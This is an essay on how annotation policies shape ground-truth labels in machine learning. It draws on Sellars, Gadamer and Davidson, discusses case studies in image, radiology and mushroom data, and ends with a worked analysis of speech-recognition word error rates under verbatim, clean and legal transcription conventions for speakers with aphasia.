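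1. Whoever senses a red patch thereby knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense a red patch.
3. People do have to learn how to know that something is of a certain kind, such as red.

If sensing were already knowing, and sensing took no learning, then knowing that things are red would take no learning either. Someone who says that sensing is learned has to say that babies learn to have sensations, which is odd. Someone who says that knowing things are red takes no learning has to credit newborns with knowledge of kinds, which most empiricists wanted to avoid. The remaining option is to deny that sensing is knowing, as Sellars does, though he accepts that people have sensations and may need them to see that something is red.

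Sellars's second argument is about reports such as "This is green." A thermometer responds reliably to heat, but it doesn't know that the room is warm. Sellars argues that a report expresses knowledge only if it has authority and the speaker recognises that authority. "This is green" has authority because people who say it in normal light are usually looking at something green. The speaker therefore has to know about normal light and how reliable such reports are, so even the simplest observation depends on other knowledge.

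Sellars argues that people can learn that their reports are reliable from earlier reports that did not have to be knowledge at the time. A child can pick up the habit of saying "green" at the right moments and only later be able to cite those moments as evidence. This is his reply to the objection that relying on earlier observations leads to a regress, since those observations would need support of their own.

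Raw labels face a similar dilemma. The pixels in the photograph of the toy are raw in the relevant sense, but they are neither correct nor incorrect. The word "gun" can be correct, but an annotator who writes it "just from looking" is using a word she had to learn and assuming that the object is the size of a pistol, not a charm on a key ring. A more basic label, such as "black L-shaped object", would also use words she had to learn.

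Sellars's argument supports the premise that annotators assign every label under some policy, at least a tacit one. It does not show that more than one policy is legitimate, and it does not support the strong claim. Sellars still thinks that observation supports theory, but he thinks that theory also supports observation. He writes that knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once." An annotator who picks up the toy and finds that it weighs almost nothing has a reason to change her label.

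Hans-Georg Gadamer, the philosopher Choi and colleagues rely on most directly for this point, is more interested in what each reader or listener brings. His word for this, *Vorurteile*, is usually translated as "prejudices" but literally means "pre-judgements". Together they form what he calls a person's horizon. He thinks they make understanding possible, because people make sense of something new by relating it to what they already understand.

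Gadamer also describes a "hermeneutic circle", in which people understand the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. Choi and colleagues apply this to transcription. A transcriber uses the sentence to interpret an unclear word, and the word may then change how she understands the sentence. A pause that first sounded like hesitation may turn out to be emphasis. The same happens with pictures. An annotator who first sees a pistol may notice a birthday cake beside it and decide that the pistol is a toy. If she then sees a box of live ammunition, the cake will no longer convince her of that.

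Gadamer's account describes the unwritten part of a policy better than Carnap's talk of rules does, since no guideline mentions birthday cakes. It is less helpful about the written part, because Gadamer's interpreter keeps revising her pre-judgements as she reads, whereas a benchmark's makers fix its labels so that thousands of people can use them unchanged. Choi and colleagues worry about this step. They accept that transcription needs pre-judgements, but consider it unjust to treat them as objective standards that nobody may contest.

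### Whether rival frameworks make sense

The American philosopher Donald Davidson raises an objection to talk of different frameworks. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) attacks the view that reality is relative to a system of concepts, so that what is real in one system may not be real in another. He suspects that the view is either exciting and unintelligible or intelligible and rather dull.

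Davidson begins by linking conceptual schemes to languages. If we can translate someone's language into ours, we share a scheme with them, so a different scheme would need a language we could not translate. To count as a scheme, it would also have to fit the facts, which for Davidson just means that most of what its speakers believe is true. A different scheme would therefore be "largely true but not translatable".

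He then argues that we can't understand truth apart from translation. He uses a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, has to imply, for example, that "*Schnee ist weiss*" is true if and only if snow is white. Stating this requires translating the German sentence into English. If that is how we understand truth in other languages, we can't make sense of a language that is mostly true but wholly untranslatable.

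Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently, and his example could come from an annotation project. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Your friend may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can tell this only because you agree with him about nearly everything else, including where the masts are. Davidson concludes that differences make sense against a shared background, and that often nothing can force us to decide whether people differ in their concepts or their beliefs.

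The two gun policies pass this test easily. The detectives and the airport staff will agree that the object on the table is plastic, can't fire and looks like a pistol. Each side can state the other's rule, and a new annotator could learn both in an afternoon. Policies have to be this intelligible because teams write them to teach to strangers. Davidson's objection therefore applies to schemes that are "incommensurable", the word Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used for scientific theories that resist translation into each other. It does not apply to annotation policies, and the middle claim requires only those.

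Two labelling policies can be easy to explain and still produce data sets that can't be compared, because the labels may omit details needed to convert one set into the other. Anyone can explain in English what "gun" means at the airport. But if the airport's data set records only "gun" and "no gun", no program can convert its labels into the detectives' labels without going back to the photographs, since nobody recorded which guns were toys.

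Davidson's argument makes the middle claim less striking. He remarks that the supposed discovery that truth is relative to a scheme has so far amounted only to the familiar fact that a sentence's truth depends on its language, and that truth of this kind "is as objective as can be." A constructivist can accept this and point out that the familiar fact is easy to forget when a score is reported only as a percentage. People who hear "yawl" can ask what the speaker meant, while a scoring program counts a mismatch as an error.

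The strong claim, that nothing beyond the framework makes a label correct, is weakened more. The two teams can understand each other only because they can talk about the same toy and agree on what it is made of and what it can do. Those shared facts do not belong to either policy. A defender might reply that they belong to a larger framework, such as English or human common sense. But a team doesn't choose that framework when it writes its guidelines, so the fact that annotation policies could have been different can't be evidence about it. Davidson would add that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of everyone sharing one either, and the word "framework" no longer explains anything.

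*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of teaching notes from Georgetown University, suggests that Davidson confuses whether we could have reason to think a community speaks a language with whether it does speak one. If so, there might be untranslatable schemes that we could not recognise. That would make a strong claim about minds very unlike ours tenable again, but it would not support one about labels, because we can translate every annotation policy that anyone has written.

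### What makes a policy legitimate

Lewis's account fits annotation policies best. Like his definitions, they are stipulations that people make for a purpose and can abandon, and whether a given object satisfies them is a matter of fact. Carnap helps separate disputes about labels that a closer look could settle from those that need a decision. Reichenbach and Friedman explain how evidence can overturn the assumptions used to gather it, but their subject is the principles without which physics could not test anything. Machine learning does not depend in this way on any particular rule about toys. Sellars shows that labels need concepts but does not say which ones. Gadamer gives a better account of what annotators do when the written rules don't cover a case.

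None of them says enough about what makes a policy legitimate. Lewis and Carnap come closest, since both judge frameworks by how well they serve people's aims. That is enough to rule out the label for objects photographed on a Tuesday, but not to choose between policies when people have different aims. Suppose a school buys a camera system that alerts the police whenever it detects a gun. The company that makes it prefers the lookalike policy, because a missed weapon could ruin its business. A boy with a water pistol would do better under the firearms policy. Knowing which policy is more useful to whom doesn't settle which one the school should adopt.

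Lewis speaks of what "our" interests require. He regards categories as social products that people form gradually through use because their purposes coincide, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)* likewise traces his concepts to social heritage and cognitive interests. The theory has little to offer where purposes conflict. Carnap trusts that work in each field will sooner or later eliminate ways of speaking that have no use. This may be true of notation in physics, but a benchmark can stay in use mainly because earlier results used it, even after people stop finding its labels informative.

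Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, begin from Reichenbach's remark that even the simplest assertion about facts is already an interpretation, and ask who decides what the ground truth is. They observe that technology companies, mostly in rich Western countries, write the labelling instructions, while many of the annotators live in poorer countries and seldom have a way to question the categories. Someone could accept everything in Lewis and Carnap and still think such a labelling policy illegitimate, because the people who apply it, or whom it describes, had no say in it. Choi and colleagues require transcription conventions to have professional recognition and an identifiable purpose, but these conditions also need an account of whose purposes count.

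Whether a policy is legitimate is therefore partly a factual question and partly a moral or political one. Tests can show whether the policy serves a stated aim and how many missed weapons or frightened children would result from each version, but not how to weigh those harms against each other or who should do the weighing. When a benchmark's makers state no aim, even the factual question has no answer, and a rule about toy guns is legitimate only in the weak sense that somebody could have a use for it.

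## The decisions that come before a label

Teams usually arrive at an annotation policy through a series of decisions, some of which don't look like decisions about what a label means. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) maps these decisions, drawing on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. All ten were based in North America and half had worked on legal texts, so the interviews are better evidence of which decisions come up than of how often they do. Many of these decisions never appear in the published papers, and teams often treat them as defaults.

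Some decisions change what the labels measure, and others change only how reliably they measure it. A decision is of the first kind if it would change the labels given by an annotator who never got tired or careless. A new rule about china dogs would change her labels, but longer breaks would not, though they would probably help ordinary annotators make fewer mistakes. In the notation used earlier, the new rule changes *r*ₚ(*x*), while the breaks change how often the recorded label departs from it.

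### Framing the problem

A team first has to choose a construct, the property it wants to capture, and an operationalisation, the procedure that turns the property into recorded values. Social scientists try to do this before they collect data. To study proficiency in mathematics, they design a test and then give it to pupils. Data scientists often have to start from existing data, according to *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). If a school has years of course grades and no test results, its "proficiency" model may instead predict grades, which can also reflect attendance and effort.

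Jaton watched a team frame a problem during fieldwork in a photography laboratory at a European technical institute from November 2013 to December 2015. He followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher who were building a program for saliency detection, the task of finding the parts of a picture that attract attention. He recorded their weekly cafeteria meetings.

Researchers had struggled to evaluate saliency programs on ordinary photographs because people disagree about what stands out. In 2007 Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the task to finding the single most salient object in a picture, which people could mark with a rectangle. They published the labelled pictures, other laboratories tested programs on them, and the narrower definition of saliency spread with the data.

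The three researchers Jaton followed wanted a broader definition because most people's photographs are cluttered, faces attract attention, and some things stand out more than others. No existing reference set had labels for all three, so they had to create their own set before they could build or test their program.

### Sampling the inputs

Choosing different inputs changes which cases a score averages over, even though the correct label for each input stays the same. Liu and colleagues began with 130,099 pictures from internet forums and search engines, and picked out 20,840 that they thought contained only one salient object. Three workers drew a rectangle on each. The team kept the roughly 13,000 pictures whose rectangles shared more than 80% of their pixels, and gave 5,000 of these to nine more workers.

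Only about one picture in six passed even the first of these filters. A program that does well on the remaining pictures can find the salient object when there obviously is one, but its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a picture of a crowded street.

Jaton's group chose 800 pictures, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and made sure that 632 of them included faces. The group was wary of a photograph of basketball players because one member recognised some of them. Viewers might look at a famous face because it is famous, and the group did not want its program to model that. Leaving out such pictures made the construct more specific, although no written definition of saliency had changed.

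ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr and other websites, where people had posted them in the 2000s. Högberg and colleagues call this a convenience sample, and note that it does not represent all photographers or everything people photograph.

### Choosing the categories

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific, so that "poodle" comes under "dog". Web searches for each concept supplied the pictures, and crowd workers judged whether each picture contained that concept. The workers therefore accepted or rejected a name that came from the search instead of naming what they saw.

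WordNet's hierarchy offers far more categories than any one test needs. For the 2012 ImageNet competition, the organisers replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with breeds of dog, to test finer distinctions. A model that mistakes a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier gets no credit for recognising a dog. Each category has the same number of test pictures, so those 90 breeds determine 9% of the score.

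Each picture in the competition has one label, even if it shows a dog on a sofa. The label is the concept the makers were collecting pictures of when they found that one, so if they were looking for dogs, "sofa" counts as a mistake even though it is true. The organisers partly allowed for this by also reporting how often the label was among a model's five best guesses, and other researchers later relabelled the pictures to permit several answers. The imaginary perfect annotator would answer "Is there a dog here?" and "What is in this picture?" differently, so allowing only one label affects what the test measures.

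Merging categories can make a score look much better. The first model reached 74% accuracy on the Martian terrain with 14 classes, and its successor reached 92% with five. The investigators wanted a map to help choose a rover landing site.

The higher figure is not evidence of a better model, because merging classes can raise accuracy even if the model's outputs stay the same. Take 100 pixels, of which the first model classified 74 correctly. All 74 remain correct after the merger, since two identical narrow labels always belong to the same broad class. Some of the 26 mistakes also become correct, namely those where the model confused two terrains that are now in one class. For fixed outputs,

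accuracy with 5 classes = accuracy with 14 classes + share of pixels confused within a broad class

The last term can't be negative. If the old model had confused two kinds of sand ripple on 18 of the 100 pixels, and both kinds now counted as "ripples", it would score 92% without retraining. Guessing also gets easier, since a random choice is right about 7% of the time with 14 classes and 20% with five.

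A fair comparison would convert the old model's outputs to the five classes and score both models on the same pixels. If the old model then reached 94%, the new one would be worse. The two published percentages aren't enough to determine which model is better.

The more accurate map may also be less useful. If a rover can cross one kind of ripple but gets stuck in the other, a map that merges the two will not help it avoid the dangerous kind. Högberg and colleagues say that mission planners would have to decide which distinctions are critical and how much accuracy they need.

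The Martian investigators could go back to their 14 classes, but users of the mushroom data set can't recover the original categories, because its compiler merged the field guide's mushrooms of "unknown edibility" into "poisonous". That label therefore means "poisonous, or not known to be safe", so it depends partly on the mushroom and partly on what experts knew when the guide was written. If someone later showed that a species of unknown edibility was safe to eat, its correct label would change.

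The merged label is probably right for someone picking mushrooms to eat, because they should avoid eating both groups. A chemist looking for toxins would want to separate them. Högberg and colleagues point out that we don't know how many papers would have reported different conclusions if "unknown" had remained a third label.

### Writing the instructions

Instructions also have to specify how much text gets one label, which can look like a clerical detail. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had studied trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, including sexualised remarks about women. People interrupt each other in court, so a single exchange might contain the same insinuation three times. Her team decided to label longer passages because it expected annotators to agree more often. This also changed what the team counted, from individual remarks to passages containing at least one,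 so the repeated insinuation counted once rather than three times. She noted that listeners may be more affected by something they hear repeatedly.

Another interviewee asked crowd workers how clear they found websites' terms of service. He had to choose between leaving in the formatting code, which made the text hard to read, and removing it, which could remove bold type and font sizes. Annotators who see only plain text can judge the wording, but they can't tell whether the website displayed an important clause in tiny letters.

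The people who apply the instructions often have little say in them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. It traces how clients' needs become instructions that determine how annotators interpret images. Replacing a supposedly biased annotator would do little good if the bias is in the client's categories.

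Teams also differ in how firmly they fix the labels beforehand. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) studied labelling teams that included subject-matter experts and found three patterns, which it calls principled, iterative and improvisational design. According to a later summary in *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, principled teams settle the labels in advance, while iterative teams expect to revise them. Improvisational teams, as the name suggests, work them out more freely as they go.

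Revising a labelling manual is often sensible, since no manual can anticipate every case, but it can leave a data set with labels made under different policies. If a team labelling dog breeds adds the category "crossbreed" in its third week, a labradoodle labelled "poodle" in the first week will keep that label unless someone goes back over the earlier pictures. High agreement among annotators in the final week would not reveal the problem.

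### Choosing the annotators

All ten of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had struggled to decide whether to use experts, crowd workers, AI models or some combination. When the task is to identify a dog's breed, better annotators mainly improve precision, because a dog-show judge will make fewer mistakes than a passer-by. When the task is to judge preference, changing the annotators can change the construct being measured. OpenAI employed 40 contractors when it used human feedback to adjust its GPT-3 language model, and its researchers described them as "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. Collecting more answers from the same 40 people would have measured their preferences more precisely, but it would not have measured the preferences of anyone else.

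Expert labels seem safer, yet they caused trouble at a large US hospital that Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, call Urbanside. They spent 11 months in 2019 observing its radiology department, sat in on 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The department's managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, were considering five AI tools:

- one that outlined brain tumours on MRI scans
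- one that estimated children's skeletal age from X-rays of the hand
- one that looked for cancer in mammograms
- one that classified suspicious areas on breast ultrasound
- one that sorted chest X-rays so that doctors could see urgent cases sooner

The tools came with impressive accuracy figures, mostly values of the AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the chance that a tool scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. The managers checked who had supplied the labels and put more trust in labels from experienced specialists. They then tested the five tools at Urbanside, using labels from their own experts, and none met expectations. In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), the same researchers write that "several" did extremely poorly, and advise buyers to examine a tool's ground truth.

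Lebovitz and colleagues' explanation is that the labels recorded the experts' "know-what", the diagnosis they reached, but not their "know-how", the practices they use to deal with uncertainty. The ultrasound tool, for example, worked from two marked regions of an image, while a radiologist can compare the ultrasound with a mammogram, order another kind of scan or recommend a biopsy.

This probably explains part of the failure, but the tools went wrong in different ways. Radiologists estimate a child's skeletal age by comparing the X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas, and hospitals do not all use the same atlas. One manager wondered whether Urbanside's standards differed from those the tool had learned. If so, the tool could have matched its developers' labels and still been wrong by Urbanside's standards, as the middle claim predicts.

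One manager complained that an outline from the brain tumour tool "takes half the scalp with it." Different standards can't justify that error, because experts may disagree about the exact edge of a tumour, but none of them would include the scalp.

The source of a mammogram label matters even when every expert follows the same standard. Radiologists in the US miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first screening. If developers train and test a tool only on radiologists' readings, it can learn to repeat some of those misses, and the test will score them as correct. In its own trials of the two breast tools, Urbanside relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement but added biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where it had them. Biopsies help establish whether the patient has cancer, while readings from more radiologists would only show more precisely what radiologists say.

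In the trial of the chest tool, the managers also changed the label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many cases went to the top of the queue. The change is reasonable if "abnormal" means "a doctor should look at this first", though it makes little sense as a claim about hearts.

### Combining the answers

When several people label an input, the team has to either merge their answers or keep them all. If the labellers are estimating the same quantity and their mistakes are independent, averaging improves precision. Urbanside averaged the estimates of two senior radiologists to get each child's skeletal age. Averaging works well if both radiologists use the same atlas, but if they use different ones, the result may be an age that neither atlas supports.

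Jaton's group combined answers in a more elaborate way. Thirty paid workers drew rectangles around whatever stood out to them, at a total cost of about $950. The researchers overlaid the rectangles to count how many workers had marked each part of a picture, and used a standard formula to discard the parts that few had marked. They then spent a week tracing the remaining objects and faces by hand.

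One of them explained why they gave only the first job to the crowd. He called what stands out "a really fuzzy decision", but said "you know where the tree ends". Tracing the tree more carefully makes the label more precise, but discarding the parts that few people marked changes what the label measures, because it determines how many people have to notice something before it counts as salient.

ImageNet's makers reduced mistakes by collecting more votes for difficult concepts, such as "Burmese cat", than for easy ones, such as "cat". They kept only pictures on which enough workers agreed, which also removed many of the most debatable cases from the test. Fast labelling may have had a similar effect. *Algorithms of Vision* (Malevé, 2021) compares the very fast labelling behind computer vision with a 2007 experiment by Fei-Fei Li, who later started ImageNet, on what people see in a photograph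 at a glance. Workers in a hurry are likely to confirm what they can recognise quickly, and a picture that needs a longer look may never get enough votes.

Adjudication is the step where a team chooses the final label or labels. Three of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label because the next stage of the project required one. Most of the interviewees who managed annotation aimed for high agreement, partly because reviewers expect it, though several said it does not guarantee correct labels. Annotators can all misunderstand an instruction in the same way. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, object more generally to treating human disagreement as technical noise.

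### Five sources of bad labels

To fix a bad label, a team needs to know what went wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of problems. The examples here are from an imaginary project on pictures of dogs.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator does not follow the instructions | A tired annotator clicks "poodle" for a husky | Retrain, give feedback or remove annotators |
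| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | No rule covers crossbreeds | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The input does not contain enough information | Only a tail is visible | Process the data again or remove the input |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values or beliefs | "Does this dog look friendly?" | Improve the instructions or categories |
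| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator gives the label | An AI model answers a survey meant for dog owners | Remove those annotators |

Only the remedies for error are mainly about precision. A new rule for crossbreeds changes the annotation policy, and removing the pictures of tails changes the sample. Replacing "friendly" with "not showing its teeth" may raise agreement, but the labels then record whether teeth are visible rather than whether the animal is friendly. Removing the AI model's answers changes whose preferences the survey measures.

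Managers often mistake other causes of disagreement for annotator error. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting annotators' work and refusing to pay for it. Disagreement on that scale more likely comes from unclear instructions or unreadable inputs, and new annotators would face the same difficulties.

Adding a "can't tell" option helps identify impossible inputs. Harvey and colleagues also recommend giving annotators the same items again later, which they suggest can help distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report such a check. It may be less useful for making this distinction than Harvey and colleagues hope, because an annotator whose instructions don't mention crossbreeds may invent a rule and apply it consistently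 for months, which would look just like a stable personal opinion. Repeating items is better at catching carelessness. Asking annotators for their reasons would probably do more to separate a missing rule from a difference in values.

### Writing the decisions down

Högberg and colleagues propose the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a model is reliable in a particular context and not in general. The term describes a way of qualifying claims, not a numerical score. For instance, a model trained on the mushroom data might reliably predict how one cautious compiler would have sorted the species in one field guide, but not whether a mushroom is poisonous.

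The experience of Jaton's group shows how much such a qualification can matter. In 2014 they submitted a paper reporting that their program outperformed existing ones on their new reference set. The conference rejected it, and the reviewers objected that the group had not also tested the program on the older sets. Among themselves, the group said that this test would make no sense because most of those sets had no more than ten pictures with faces. Jaton adds that their program would have lost. A year later they submitted the same program and data to a smaller conference, presenting the reference set as the main contribution, and won an award for best short paper.

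Jaton goes too far in concluding that programs built on different ground truths can't be ranked against each other, only described as different. The group could have run every program on both the old and new sets and reported all the results. Readers would then have learned which program was better at finding one central object and which at handling cluttered scenes with faces. The reviewers were right that winning on a test of your own making doesn't show that your program is better overall, but as the group said, the old tests did not measure what it cared about.

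Högberg and colleagues want researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem where they can, and to compare the results. They also want dataset documentation to explain the choices behind the labels and how other choices might have changed the outcome. Current practice often falls well short. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of language datasets annotated for negation, which found that a third had no annotation guidelines. In another case, undocumented processing had made public MRI data artificially easy to work with, and Högberg and colleagues report that performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

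Högberg and colleagues respond to the objection that all this is too much work. They argue that the work is necessary if ground truths are to be meaningful, reliable and properly used, and that the effort should be weighed against the consequences of overestimating a model and adopting it where it does harm. That is a good argument for some documentation, but it leaves open how much is enough. Nobody can describe every alternative to every choice, and a small laboratory has fewer resources for trying than a large company.

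Documentation takes less work if teams prioritize the decisions that change what the labels measure. Later users usually can't work out these decisions from the labels, but they can often estimate the rate of careless mistakes by checking a sample. One extra column in the mushroom data would have preserved the "unknown" cases. Publishing the checks that teams already make would also take little work. Eight of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees checked some of the labels to see whether they seemed right, but did not publish what they found.

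Högberg and colleagues deny that collecting more data would remove the dependence on earlier choices, and they are right about data collected in the same way. Labelling a million more mushrooms by the same rule would still not separate the poisonous ones from those of unknown edibility.

Documentation has limits. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl found that the standards behind one benchmark depended on less visible work to keep the people involved aligned, and a written protocol is likely to leave much of that work out. Users may also have no alternative benchmark. In *Groundwork for AI*, Jaton (2023) studied a benchmark for personalised cancer immunotherapy, which directs a patient's immune system against their own tumour. Högberg and colleagues report that researchers had doubts about the benchmark's accuracy but kept using it because it was the only working one for the task.

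## Speech transcripts as a test case

Speech recognition is a cleaner test of the middle claim than mushrooms or maps of Mars, because researchers can keep the recording and the system's output the same and change only the transcript against which they score the output. Linguists were arguing about how to transcribe speech long before engineers were.

In *Transcription as Theory* (1979), the linguist Elinor Ochs argued that every transcript is selective and that researchers select according to their theories. She studied children's language, where a transcript's layout can mislead because readers tend to take each line as a response to the line above it. Adults usually do respond to each other, but small children often carry on with their own topic, so a child's remark can look like a bad answer to a question when the child wasn't answering it at all.

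In *The Politics of Transcription* (2000), Mary Bucholtz separated decisions about what to transcribe from decisions about how to write it. Suppose a police officer and a suspect both pronounce "going to" as "gonna". A transcriber who writes "going to" for the officer and "gonna" for the suspect has heard both correctly, but readers may think the suspect is less educated. Choi and colleagues adopt Bucholtz's view that such choices reflect and reproduce power relations between speakers and institutions.

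### One sentence, three transcripts

The verbatim, clean and legal conventions differ mainly in which fillers and stumbles they keep, though a clean transcript, also called non-verbatim, may tidy the grammar too. Suppose someone says "um I was go- going to the the store". The verbatim transcript has nine words, counting "go-" as one. The clean transcript, "I was going to the store", has six. A legal transcriber might write "um I was going to the store", which has seven. The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate,

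WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the output from the reference transcript, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. Two recognisers that hear every word correctly, but follow different conventions, get these scores:

| Output | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "um I was go- going to the the store" | 0/9 = 0% | 2/7 = 29% | 3/6 = 50% |
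| "I was going to the store" | 3/9 = 33% | 1/7 = 14% | 0/6 = 0% |

The two outputs differ by the same three words whichever one is the reference, but those words raise the error rate more against the clean reference because it is shorter. A recogniser that writes down fillers therefore has a higher error rate under the "wrong" convention than one that omits them. Writing "shore" instead of "store", however, would be an error under all three conventions.

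The legal column is the least certain. Choi and colleagues say in a conference abstract that legal transcripts strictly preserve false starts, but in their full paper they allow transcribers to tidy a false start within a word. If "go-" stays in, both legal scores change.

### The AphasiaBank experiment

Choi and colleagues tried this on recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and control speakers who do not. They used 8 hours and 58 minutes of speech from 59 people. Twenty-nine were controls, 18 had fluent aphasia (they speak easily but often produce the wrong words or sounds) and 12 had non-fluent aphasia (their speech is slow and effortful). Annotators at Rev, a transcription company, wrote a verbatim, a non-verbatim and a legal transcript of the speech.

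The team scored seven system configurations. Five were modes of Rev's own recogniser, Rev AI, which lets customers choose a convention. The other two were Whisper-large-v3, an open model from OpenAI that tends to write clean text, and CrisperWhisper, a Whisper variant trained to keep disfluencies. The table gives each WER as a percentage.

| System | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Non-verbatim reference |
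|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI v2, verbatim mode | 9.81 | 10.46 | 17.38 |
| Rev AI v2, non-verbatim mode | 16.18 | 11.46 | 9.04 |
| Rev AI v3, verbatim mode | 10.60 | 11.94 | 17.83 |
| Rev AI v3, non-verbatim mode | 16.95 | 12.71 | 9.60 |
| Rev AI v3, legal mode | 16.00 | 10.96 | 14.76 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 23.85 | 20.48 | 19.19 |
| CrisperWhisper | 29.67 | 26.20 | 30.65 |

The output in the first row scores 9.81% against one reference and 17.38% against the clean transcript. Nearly all of the difference comes from words that the recogniser wrote and the clean transcript leaves out. Insertions rise from 2.18% to 12.26%, while substitutions, which are more likely to be words the recogniser misheard, fall from 4.82% to 3.82%.

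The ranking of the two main Rev AI modes depends on the reference transcript. Verbatim mode leads by more than six points under the verbatim reference and trails by more than eight under the non-verbatim one. As the middle claim predicts, we can't say which mode is more accurate without specifying what kind of transcript is wanted.

Other comparisons in the same table don't depend on the convention. Whisper does worse than every Rev AI mode under all three references. Version 2 of Rev AI beats version 3 in both the verbatim and non-verbatim modes under every reference, though by small margins. Choi and colleagues say each system does best under the convention that matches it, but CrisperWhisper is an exception, since its lowest error rate is against the legal reference.

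The choice of reference also changes the gap between groups of speakers. For version 2 in verbatim mode, the verbatim reference gives a WER of 4.03% for controls and 17.53% for people with non-fluent aphasia, a gap of 13.50 percentage points. The non-verbatim reference gives 8.76% and 30.44%, a gap of 21.68 points. For version 2 in non-verbatim mode, the gap is 19.84 points with the verbatim reference and 10.72 with the non-verbatim one. Which mode has the smaller gap between the two groups therefore also depends on the reference.

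Choi and colleagues describe the first change as a 60% increase in unfairness, but this holds only if unfairness is measured as the difference between the two groups' error rates. The WER for non-fluent speakers is 4.3 times that for controls under the verbatim reference and 3.5 times under the non-verbatim one. By this ratio, the non-verbatim reference makes the system look slightly fairer.

The sample is small, and Choi and colleagues give no margins of error. The 12 non-fluent speakers contribute only 2.3 hours of speech, so the gap between groups could be quite different with another 12 people. These limits don't affect the finding that one set of outputs got two very different scores, which is simple arithmetic on these recordings.

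### Reporting more than one score

Choi and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a WER-Range, the lowest and highest WER across all legitimate conventions. For version 2 in verbatim mode, the range is 9.81% to 17.38%. They also propose a WER-Set, which lists the score under each convention.

The full list is much more useful than the range alone. The ranges for the verbatim modes of versions 2 and 3 overlap almost completely, so a reader who saw only the ranges would probably think that the better version depended on the convention. The full list shows version 2 ahead every time. CrisperWhisper has the narrowest range, 4.45 points, because it does badly under every reference, so a narrow range isn't a sign of quality.

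They reject averaging the scores, because a system whose scores range from 10% to 14% can have the same average as one whose scores range from 5% to 19%. An average also gives every convention equal weight, which suits neither a speech clinic nor a company that makes captions.

Extra transcripts cost money, but a benchmark's makers pay for them only once. Choi and colleagues suggest starting with several transcripts for 10 to 20% of the recordings and continuing only if the scores differ widely. They also suggest writing "15% (non-verbatim)" instead of "15%", which costs nothing and would prevent many misunderstandings.

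A range also depends on which conventions it includes. Court reporting standards meet the three conditions Choi and colleagues set for a legitimate convention, and so does CHAT, a format for clinical and child speech that marks timed pauses and codes mistaken sounds.

These conditions apply to a convention in general rather than to its use on a given recording, so a legal transcript of a clinical interview counts even if it is never needed for legal purposes. Someone choosing a recogniser for a speech clinic could reasonably ignore the legal column. It is also odd that the experiment didn't include CHAT, since the argument relies heavily on clinicians having developed their own ways of transcribing aphasic speech. The verbatim transcripts came from a general transcription company that followed its own guidelines.

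### The charge of epistemic injustice

Choi and colleagues call scoring everyone against one convention "reference monism", and they think it is unjust as well as uninformative. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who uses "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes listeners believe someone less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Her main example of the second kind is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no shared name for it.

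Aphasic speech doesn't quite fit Fricker's example, because conventions for transcribing it already exist. Choi and colleagues therefore also draw on later work by Trystan Goetze, who describes groups that have the concepts they need though outsiders haven't adopted those concepts, and Gaile Pohlhaus, who describes dominant groups that refuse to learn such concepts. Choi and colleagues use "hermeneutical gap" for the difference between what a speaker contributes and what a convention can record of it. These ideas still fit only loosely, since mostly clinicians, not people with aphasia, developed the clinical conventions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with conventions that researchers develop for communities they study.

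To measure the cost, they define an epistemic injustice distance, or EID. If a benchmark enforces convention *q*, then for a group of speakers

EID = average over utterances of (WER under *q* − lowest WER under any legitimate convention)

With version 2 in verbatim mode and the non-verbatim reference enforced, they calculate an EID of 4.73 points for controls (8.76 − 4.03) and 12.91 points for non-fluent speakers (30.44 − 17.53). They interpret the 8.18-point difference as an extra burden that the choice of convention places on non-fluent speakers.

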